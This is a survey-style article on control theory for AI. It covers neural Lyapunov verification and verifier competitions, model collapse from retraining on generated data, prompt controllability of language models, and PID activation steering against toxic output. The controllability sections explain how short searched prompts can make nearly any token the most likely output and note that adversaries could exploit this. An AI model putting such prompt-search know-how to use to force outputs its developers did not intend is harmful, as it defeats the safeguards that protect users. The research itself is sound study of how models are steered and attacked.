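A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, and the 2D version moves only in a vertical plane. In the last row, the new region is 164 times larger, which in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times wider in each direction. Part of the drop in the last column comes from geometry, since even the largest ball that fits in a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it. The boxes also differ between systems. Still, for the larger systems, the proof covers a small part of the states the designers chose to consider.

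Verification work also grows quickly. α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes for the first pendulum, 154 million for the quadrotor with a known state and 2.7 billion for the one with an estimated state. When it did not start from the training boxes, it did not finish the last of these within 12 hours. Training took between 1.7 minutes and two hours, often longer than with the earlier method. Li and colleagues report a smaller speed-up for a 2D quadrotor, where certified training made the model five times faster to verify.

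### The verification competitions

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers from different teams on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement by α,β-CROWN's developers that a new method of trimming boxes could cut both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

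The 2026 competition included a Lyapunov benchmark based on the 2D quadrotor, with six state variables and 80 questions. Each question is whether the stability conditions hold throughout a ring of states where V lies between two values. The time limits averaged 27 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN and a newcomer, Vibecheck, settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. No other program proved any. A counterexample shows that V does not prove stability in that ring, but the loop may still be stable there.

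The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and trained its networks with Shi and colleagues' method, which may have favored α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck got the same score, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team's software. Vibecheck's two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent.

The benchmarks suggest that the number of weights isn't the main obstacle to verification. PyRAT, another verifier, proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but none of the Lyapunov properties, for which Ladner and colleagues list a network with 275 weights. The image properties concern small changes to particular pictures, whereas a Lyapunov property covers a wide range of states, and whether it holds can depend on small differences between V now and V one step later.

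A proof by computer also depends on the verifier being correct. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organizers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They would eventually like to require verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

### When the plant model is wrong or missing

The certificate applies to the model of the plant, so it may not hold for the real plant if the model is inaccurate. In the sector example, the proof still works if the true coefficient is anywhere from 1.1 to just under 1.2. At 1.2 the multiplier can reach 1, so the error may never shrink.

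Li and colleagues allow for bounded disturbances by adding the disturbance w as an input to the verifier, which gives an input-to-state guarantee of the kind described earlier. In the sector example, if |w| never exceeds 0.25, a state that starts within 2.5 of zero stays within 2.5. Each independent disturbance adds a dimension to the verification problem.

An unknown constant load on the plant would move the equilibrium, so a proof for the old equilibrium would no longer show where the system settles. Contraction analysis does not require knowing the equilibrium, because it proves that nearby paths approach each other. Li and colleagues show how to check this with α,β-CROWN. But the check covers pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables, and it requires first proving that paths stay in the region.

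Many controllers can't measure the whole state and have to estimate it from the available readings. Shi and colleagues handle this case, called output feedback, by adding the estimation errors to the state, so the two-variable pendulum in the table becomes a four-variable problem. A proof that assumes an exact model guarantees no margin against the kind of model error in Doyle's counterexample.

An engineer who has recorded data from the plant but no equation for it can train a network to imitate the plant, then verify the loop with that network in the plant's place. The competition's quadrotor benchmark does this, so its proofs are about a learned approximation of the quadrotor. To extend such a proof to the real plant, the engineer has to bound how much the network differs from the plant and treat that difference as a disturbance.

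A Lipschitz constant L for the model's error makes it possible to bound that error using recorded data. If every state lies within a distance r of a recorded one, the error is at most the largest recorded error plus L·r. Data alone can't provide a bound, because the plant might do anything between the recorded states. The amount of data needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 20 points per variable has 400 points for two variables and 25.6 billion for eight. Shi and colleagues note that many earlier studies relied on sampling without a formal guarantee, and that some assumed a Lipschitz constant without computing it.

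For random systems, V only has to fall on average. Suppose x is multiplied at each step by either 0.5 or 1.2, with equal probability. The average of the squared multipliers is (0.25 + 1.44)/2 = 0.845, so x² falls by 15.5% a step on average, even though it rises on about half the steps. A standard theorem then limits the risk of a large deviation. If x starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 2.5 is at most 1/2.5², or 16%. This is weaker than a guarantee that x never reaches 2.5, and it requires knowing the probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

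### What a language model breaks

A language model is a kind of network that these tools accept. Li and colleagues include transformers, the architecture behind most language models, among the functions that α,β-CROWN can represent. If the weights are available, the controller is known exactly. The difficulties come from the size of the input, how the model chooses words, and the rest of the loop.

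The most obvious problem is the size of the input. If each token (a word or part of one) enters the model as 4,096 numbers, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 4.1 million variables, while the largest system in the table has eight. Halving the range of each of just 100 variables produces about 10³⁰ boxes. Restricting the proof to tiny changes around one input makes it easier, but even this is hard for transformers. The 2026 competition included 200 cases that tested two image transformers, with only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, against changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether reported proofs are correct.

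Text also cannot change in the small, continuous steps that these proofs need. Replacing a word swaps one embedding vector for another, and most points in a box around a word's embedding vector correspond to no word. The output can change abruptly as well. If a model always picks the most likely token and two candidates have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny change in its activations can switch the choice, and everything it writes afterward may differ. The step from activations to the chosen token therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, those probabilities change smoothly, but only the weaker, stochastic kind of proof is available.

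The plant is usually a bigger obstacle to a stability proof than the language model. For an agent, the plant includes the tools, web pages, files and people that respond to what the agent writes. Nobody has an equation for these, or a justified bound on the error in approximating them.

An agent also lacks an equilibrium while it is working, because its context usually gets longer at each step and so its state does not repeat. A designer could instead track a summary, such as the number of tests that a program still fails, and treat zero as the goal. But this count doesn't determine what happens next, as a state would, because two programs that each fail three tests can respond very differently to the same edit. To use the count as a Lyapunov function, the designer would have to prove that it falls for every program and every context that the agent might encounter.

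## Models retrained on data they have influenced, 2020 to 2026

The proofs in the previous section begin after training has ended, so the network's weights stay fixed while the loop runs. A model in use also belongs to a slower loop. Its outputs change what people do and publish, developers collect the results as new data, and those data train the next version. One trip round this loop is one retraining. (A fixed model that keeps rewriting the same text is in a different loop, because its weights never change.)

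### Predictions that change their own targets

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this loop a general mathematical form. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. Retraining replaces θ with the parameters that have the lowest average loss on D(θ). An equilibrium is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

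If θ changes by one unit, the data distribution shifts by at most ε, the sensitivity. This shift is measured as the least average distance that data points must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Each unit of shift changes the slope of the loss by at most β, the smoothness constant. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction, a change of εβ in the slope moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. This bounds the loop gain, so retraining converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point when εβ/γ is below 1, or equivalently when ε is below γ/β.

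A traffic forecast can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose a road has an average delay of m = 30 minutes when the forecast is zero, and each minute of forecast delay changes the actual average by ε minutes because drivers take other roads. Retraining on squared error sets the forecast to the last observed average, so θ(t+1) = m + εθ(t). For this loss β equals γ, and the loop converges when |ε| is below 1. If ε = −0.5, a first forecast of 10 leads to 25, 17.5, 21.25 and 19.4, and the forecasts settle at m/(1 − ε) = 20. If ε = −1.2, the same first forecast leads to 18, 8.4, 19.9 and 6.1, moving away from the equilibrium at 13.6. Moving the forecast only halfway to each new estimate would change the gain from −1.2 to −0.1, and the forecasts would converge to that equilibrium.

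Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 and no equilibrium exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Neural networks break a different condition because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that condition but requires a stronger one on how the data respond to the model.

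Retraining may converge to a model that does not have the lowest loss. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, each case has a feature X of +1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of a positive outcome is 0.5 + θX, and the actual probability is 0.5 + (m + εθ)X. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining settles at θ = m/(1 − ε) = 0.143, where the predictions of 64% for X = +1 and 36% for X = −1 are correct. The loss is lowest at θ = m/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. For X = +1, that model predicts 75% when the actual frequency is 67.5%, but its exaggerated predictions move the actual frequencies further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

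### Training only on generated data

Generative models influence their training data more directly, because their outputs can become training data without anybody acting on them. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. Every fit adds a small random error, which nothing corrects because the original data are gone. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that with a fixed sample size the curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. They call such degradation model collapse.

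The collapse established by the proof can be slow. With 100 samples, the typical variance falls by about 1% per generation and halves in about 70 generations. With a million samples, halving takes about 700,000 generations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar calculation for a model that copies the frequencies in its training data. The expected time until only one output remains is proportional to the size of the dataset, so they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

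Rare items disappear much sooner. If an item makes up one part in M of a distribution, a sample of M items has about a 37% chance of missing it, however large M is. Once a sample misses the item, a model that only copies frequencies can never produce it again. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this kind of loss is a real threat and that its speed is unclear.

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token passage in the training set, and the researchers trained the next generation on these continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance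 fell only slightly.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 version of the study, the models' average error on real text rose, then fell and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the results do not show runaway error. The experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and therefore narrows the data at every generation, on top of any narrowing caused by finite samples.

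### Keeping the original data

A fixed set of real data in every training run pulls the model back. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, add λ generated items for every real one and prove that retraining is stable if

λ(1 + L·d/α) < 1/2.

Here d is the distance between the real distribution and the best one that the model can represent, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that best model, and L bounds how much the curvature of the likelihood changes with the data. If q is the left-hand side of the condition, the loop gain is at most q/(1 − q). Even for a model that can represent the data perfectly, the condition requires λ below 1/2, which means that less than a third of the training set can be generated data.

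That limit is conservative. For a model that only fits an average, the retrained value is (m + λθ)/(1 + λ), where m is the real average, so the actual loop gain is λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for every λ. Bertrand and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient and leave open whether a similar one is necessary. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples and a first model that is already close to the best one, so it does not give the size of the region of attraction.

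Their experiments with image generators were consistent with this. With 50,000 small images, one diffusion model stayed stable even at λ = 1. With 70,000 images of faces, the same type of model was stable for λ below 0.5 but could diverge at λ = 1. Training on generated images alone caused divergence in every case.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

New text on the web accumulates alongside the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which each generation of small language models trained on a dataset of children's stories and then generated a new dataset of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The models had 9 to 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written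 the "real" stories.

For linear regression, the difference can be calculated exactly. Each generation labels the same inputs with the previous model's predictions plus random noise. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. These contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

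| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing generated set | Accumulate | If all the added data were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Accumulating data bounds the error but does not remove it. Each generation's model equals the previous one plus new noise divided by n, so old errors keep their full size. In control terms, the loop gain is still 1, but the disturbances shrink fast enough for their total effect to stay bounded. In the last column, the error is slightly larger than at the start, even with a thousand times as much data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating generated data gives a poorer final model than training purely on real data.

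Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that the error of an image model trained on faces kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and that details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

### What the later theorems settled

The dispute over model collapse was partly about its definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

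In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, whether more data still improves the model. In their regression setting, a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This is because adding more data from the same mix of sources doesn't remove their bias. If 1% of the data in a simple average comes from a source that is off by 10, the average is off by 0.1 however much data there is. The paper's result is compatible with the bounded error in the table.

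Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that models trained on accumulating data can collapse or avoid it, depending on the conditions. Each generation adds n generated items, and the next model is fitted by maximum likelihood to all the data so far. If the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, and some other standard conditions hold, the error after T generations is of order 1/√n. This bound doesn't grow with T, although n must increase with the logarithm of T. Under these conditions, the models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data, 1/T, goes to zero.

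Without smoothness, accumulation can fail as early as the second model. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong. A single stray sample is enough to cause this failure, because the second model can raise the likelihood enormously by placing a tall, narrow spike on that point.

Barzilai and Shamir call this construction artificial and argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. One of those assumptions is that every small change in the parameters alters the model's output distribution. This looks doubtful for large networks, because a network with redundant weights can change in some ways without affecting its output, as Rohrs's controller could under a constant command.

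### How much human data is enough?

In Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, each round adds μ fresh human items for every generated one, and all data accumulate. The model generates text at a temperature T, a setting that makes likely outputs even likelier when it is below 1. In the long run, the model's distribution θ follows

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + disturbance,

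where θ₀ is the human distribution and τ(θ) is the model's distribution after the temperature adjustment. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, as a Lyapunov function, Marchi and colleagues prove that θ ends up near an equilibrium if μ is large enough.

When two possible outputs are equally common in human text and T = 0.5, the balanced equilibrium is stable if μ is above 1. If μ = 0.5, the model instead settles at a stable but wrong equilibrium, with 79% for one output and 21% for the other. With no human data, one output takes over completely. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) found in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that the model's distribution either collapses to a few outputs or, in the opposite case, becomes uniform over many.

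The 2026 paper concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than an earlier analysis implied, but its theorem proves only that a certain ratio of human to generated data is sufficient. If the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and T = 1, that ratio is at least two million to one. Yet at T = 1 the temperature adjustment does nothing, so without disturbances the equation converges to the human distribution for any positive μ.

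By late 2026, theory supported the view that retraining on synthetic data causes collapse under some conditions but not others. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes stability as dependent on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and how the training set grows.

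### Data that a verifier has graded

Most of these theorems assume that generated data enter training unfiltered. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the worst predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, because leading laboratories keep their old data and filter new data increasingly well. Their argument covers pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Developers also train models on answers graded by a verifier, such as a set of tests or another model.

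Even an imperfect verifier can bring in information from outside the loop, as the fixed cost estimate did in the bookseller example. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes earlier work on when such a verifier is good enough to recover the best possible classifier, based on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are correct. If 82% of the next model's answers are correct and the same verifier filters them, 93% of the accepted answers are correct.

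An error that the verifier favors can spread by the same arithmetic. Suppose 1% of answers contain a persuasive mistake, and the verifier accepts 95% of those answers and 80% of the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of that mistake by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. After 20 rounds it appears in 24% of answers. If at least 16% of each training set were human data free of the mistake, the loop gain would fall below 1 and the mistake would die out.

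Filtering can also narrow the data even when it lets in no errors. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) bounds a model's error on the true distribution by its error on the filtered data plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. A verifier that accepts only correct answers of a familiar kind can make the error on the filtered data small while leaving that distance large.

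These calculations treat the acceptance rates as fixed. If developers retrain the verifier on accepted answers, its rates can drift along with the model it grades, and it no longer corrects that model independently.

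## Steering a single language model, 2023 to 2026

A language model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so changing its output during that time requires changing its input or its internal computation as it runs. In 2023, researchers began to treat this as a control problem. Some treated the prompt as the control input and studied which outputs a prompt can produce. Others adjusted the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, and described the adjustment as a feedback controller.

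### Text generation as a control system

The reachable set of a system is the set of all outputs or states that some permitted input can produce. For example, a heater can hold a room at any temperature from the outdoor temperature up to some maximum. Temperatures below the outdoor temperature are outside the reachable set, however good the thermostat is.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to text. The state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, the operator either adds a token, which is the control input, or lets the model add one. The output is the last few tokens. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model write it. It doesn't count as reached if the operator writes it.

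This system differs from an aircraft or a heated room in that its state gets longer at every step, as an agent's context does, and the operator and the model take turns instead of acting at the same time. Bhargava and colleagues remove the randomness of sampling by always taking the most likely token, so the state alone determines what the model writes.

### Two definitions of controllability

Roughly speaking, a system is controllable if its operator can take it from any state to any other. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, May 2023) applied the term to chatbots after users had led a popular one into conversations that readers found disturbing. In the paper, the targets are meanings, each defined as a set of sentences that a chosen classification rule treats as equivalent, so "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" could count as one target.

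They first show that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. A user who gets the desired answer once in a million attempts has little control over the model. They therefore define controllability as reaching the target almost certainly, and conclude that a chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings. This conclusion depends on conditions that they argue today's models largely meet. They add that an adversary could exploit this controllability, and that designers could build in safeguards similar to a robot's obstacle avoidance.

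Bhargava and colleagues define controllability over exact token sequences, including gibberish. By their definition, a model is controllable only if, for every starting text and every possible sequence, some prompt makes the model produce that sequence. They object that Soatto and colleagues' result is hard to use in practice because it covers only meaningful sentences, excluding strange inputs and outputs that may occur in real systems.

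Nobody can check every sequence, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a measure that experiments can estimate. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of starting texts paired with target outputs if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce the target. A model can score well on one collection and badly on another.

Both definitions concern what an input can achieve and do not address stability, which Soatto and colleagues leave for later work. A prompt that produces a certain answer in one conversation may fail in a slightly different one.

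### What one attention head cannot reach

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token in the text and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on how far a prompt can move this average.

Take one token of the existing text. Let y be the head's output for it without a prompt, and g the total weight of the existing tokens before the head scales the weights to add up to 1. A prompt of k tokens adds vectors v₁ to v_k with weights c₁ to c_k, and the output becomes

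(g·y + c₁v₁ + … + c_k·v_k) / (g + c₁ + … + c_k).

Suppose the target is a vector y*. Split y into a part that points along y* and a part at right angles to it, called y⊥. To reach the target, the prompt has to cancel the right-angled part completely. If no prompt token can have a weight above c or a vector longer than v, the prompt can cancel at most k·c·v, so the target is unreachable whenever

‖y⊥‖ > k·c·v / g.

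For example, if g = 20, c = 2 and v = 1, each prompt token can cancel at most 0.1. If ‖y⊥‖ is 0.7, no prompt of six tokens or fewer can reach the target. The theorem doesn't determine whether a seven-token prompt can.

In the theorem, c and v come from the head's weight matrices and the lengths of the token vectors. The largest possible weight is c = e^α, where α is proportional to how strongly two of those matrices can stretch a vector. Because c grows exponentially with α, the limit on the right can easily become too large to exclude anything. If the prompt's token vectors can be as long as those in the existing text, the theorem excludes nothing once the prompt has as many tokens as that text.

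The theorem also concerns the output vector of a single attention head, and many different vectors can lead to the same word. A full model has many heads with other components between them, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to cover these as an open problem.

### What short prompts can reach

For whole models, Bhargava and colleagues relied on experiments. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the model output a chosen token next. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in Wikipedia, the search found a prompt for over 97% of the 5,000 passages in all three models tested, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

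The real next token is a fairly easy target, since a good model often ranks it highly anyway. In a harder test on 25 passages, the targets were the model's 75 most likely next tokens, and the search reached at least 85% of them in every model. Another test drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, and the search reached 46% of them in Falcon-7b.

Anyone can confirm that a token is reachable by rerunning the prompt that the search found. But the search may miss prompts that work, so some tokens counted as unreachable may be reachable, and the true percentages could be higher.

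The length of the prompt needed to make a token the most likely one was almost unrelated to the token's initial probability. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

This is possible because a token's probability depends on the text before it, and a prompt changes that text. After "The capital of France is", the word "seven" is extremely unlikely. If the same words follow several examples in which the answer to every question is "seven", then "seven" may be the most likely next word. A word's low probability after one text therefore doesn't limit how likely it can be after another.

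A model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. A word with a probability of one in a million therefore scores ln(500,000), or about 13.1 points, lower than a word with a probability of 50%. A prompt that closes this gap and keeps every other word's score lower makes the unlikely word the output. So a developer who observes that a model almost never produces some output in ordinary use can't conclude that no prompt can produce it.

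These results cover only one token of output, and a count shows that short prompts can't do as well with longer outputs. If a model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to one continuation. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 65,536 times as many eleven-token outputs as prompts of up to ten tokens. From any given text, those prompts can therefore reach at most about one in 65,536 of the outputs. Most of the rest are gibberish, so the count doesn't show whether useful outputs are reachable.

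### GenCtrl: what ordinary prompts can reach

Most people write their prompts without a computer search. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study which outputs a model can produce from a family of prompts chosen by the tester, such as "Generate a story that is X formal" with X drawn at random between 0 and 1. The tester also chooses a set of opening conversations and a way to measure the output, which in this example is a classifier that scores formality from 0 to 1. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights.

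It divides the range of scores into N intervals and samples conversations until it has probably hit every interval that matters. Suppose an interval has a probability of at least p under the chosen family of prompts. The chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of N such intervals is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

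m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and at least N samples in any case. With ten intervals and p = δ = 0.05, m is 104. No assumption about how the model works enters the calculation.

Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 responses to estimate which intervals were truly reachable, then ran the method 200 times. With 104 samples, the method met the guaranteed 95% confidence, though about 40 would have been enough.

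Cheng and colleagues next look for the scores that are reachable from nearly every opening conversation, which they call the controllable set. They sample many openings, estimate the reachable set for each, and keep only the intervals that appear in every estimated set. An interval that appears in the samples for fewer than 90% of openings has a chance below 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, of appearing for all of 60 randomly chosen ones. At the settings they used, the formality test needs roughly 60 openings with 200 conversations from each, or about 12,000 conversations.

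If a score is missing from the estimate, the tester can conclude with the stated confidence that prompts from the chosen family rarely produce it. A prompt outside the family might still produce it every time. The guarantee also no longer holds if the tester changes the openings or the classifier. "Unreachable" is therefore a much weaker claim in Cheng and colleagues' work than in the attention theorem, which covers every prompt up to a given length.

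In the main experiments, the first prompt contained worked examples, and the conversation lasted up to five turns. After a wrong answer, an automatic message gave the model the score it had produced and the score the user had requested. The table gives the share of the requested range that was controllable.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a given formality | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
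| String of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number, as requested | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

No model did best on every task, and success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7% of the range of average word lengths, where it often produced stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Without worked examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns. In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models had larger controllable sets. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

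If there is even one opening from which the model never produces a given score, the measure removes that score from the set. SmolLM3-3B failed the test on the even-or-odd task for this reason, although it was accurate on average.

This definition of reachability is also lenient because it counts a score as reachable if any request in the family produces it, even a request for a different score. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range of color saturation, yet the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could eventually get any level of saturation but had almost no control over which level a given request produced.

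The conversations also show that feedback worked imperfectly. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 25.65%, its first attempt scored 12.27%, and after one correction it reached 25.24%. Many other runs overshot the target, even though the user's message gave the model the target and its score after every turn. In one run with a target of 96.31%, the first attempt scored 99.72%, the next three scored between 99.62% and 99.64%, and the model then repeated an earlier sentence. The remaining error of about 3.3 points was within the experiment's tolerance of 10 points, so the run counted as a success.

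### Proportional, integral and derivative control

A steady-state error is one that remains after a control loop has settled. Engineers usually correct it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is common in industry, robotics and aircraft.

Consider a car's cruise control on a hill. Let e be the target speed minus the actual speed, in km/h, and let u be the speed that the controller adds at each step. The slope takes away 1 km/h per step, so

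e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) + 1.

A proportional controller sets u to a fixed multiple of the current error, u = K_p·e. With K_p = 0.5, the error settles at 2, because a correction of 0.5 × 2 = 1 offsets the hill. The error can't settle at zero, because the controller would then add nothing and the hill would slow the car again. Raising K_p to 0.8 reduces the steady-state error to 1.25, but no value below the stability limit of 2 removes it.

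An integral term adds K_i times the sum of all past errors. While the car is too slow, this sum grows until the integral term alone offsets the hill and the error can be zero. The disadvantage is that the car then overshoots its target speed, because the sum is still large when the error first reaches zero. The sum shrinks only while the car is going too fast.

A derivative term adds K_d times the latest change in the error. When the error is falling quickly, this term reduces the correction and limits the overshoot. The table shows the error with K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.2 and K_d = 0.3, starting from the target speed at the foot of the hill.

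| Step | Proportional | With integral | With integral and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 1.98 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 2.00 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| 11 | 2.00 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Long run | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest overshoot is 0.45 km/h without the derivative term and 0.39 with it.

### Layers as time steps

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by modifying its internal activations while it runs. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that several popular steering methods are proportional controllers, and that adding integral and derivative terms improves them. They treat the model's layers as time steps.

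The method uses two sets of prompts, for example one that leads to polite text and one that leads to toxic text. At each layer k, it averages the activations over each set. The polite average is the target, and the error r(k) is the polite average minus the toxic average. The controller adds a steering vector u(k) to the activations of the toxic run before the next layer processes them.

A layer is a complicated function, but near the target activations a matrix can approximate it. Let A(k) be the average of these matrices over the examples. The error then follows

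r(k+1) = A(k)·(r(k) − u(k)) + w(k).

The term w(k) is a disturbance that arises because the examples differ and the layers are not exactly linear. The cruise-control equation is the special case where A and w are both 1.

Activation Addition, the simplest steering method, is proportional control because it adds a fixed multiple of r(k), so u(k) = K_p·r(k). Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) uses the same rule but can compute each layer's vector after applying the corrections to earlier layers. Directional Ablation removes the part of each activation that points along the steering vector, and Nguyen and colleagues count it as proportional control too.

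If A and w were constant single numbers, proportional control would leave a steady-state error of w/(1 − A(1 − K_p)), which is 2 in the cruise-control example. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose PID Steering, which sets

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1)).

They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and on a 150-layer network with random weights. At each layer they measured how much of the average error still pointed in its original direction. With proportional steering, this amount leveled off above zero. The integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The measurement doesn't include error that has turned in other directions, so some error can remain even when the value is zero.

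### Results on toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make two models write less toxic text, using 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit it. The table shows results for the unsteered models, layer-by-layer Mean-AcT (the strongest proportional method overall on the toxicity measures), and PID Steering applied to Mean-AcT. Steered results are averages over ten runs, with the reported spread. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

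| Model and measure | Unsteered | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B: toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.68 ± 0.21% | 0.51 ± 0.21% |
| Gemma2-2B: toxic, by Llama judge | 13.42% | 3.23 ± 0.44% | 2.90 ± 0.55% |
| Gemma2-2B: perplexity | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 |
| Gemma2-2B: MMLU | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B: toxic, by classifier | 5.80% | 1.21 ± 0.41% | 0.72 ± 0.49% |
| Llama3-8B: toxic, by Llama judge | 15.00% | 5.09 ± 0.64% | 4.36 ± 0.81% |
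| Llama3-8B: perplexity | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B: MMLU | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

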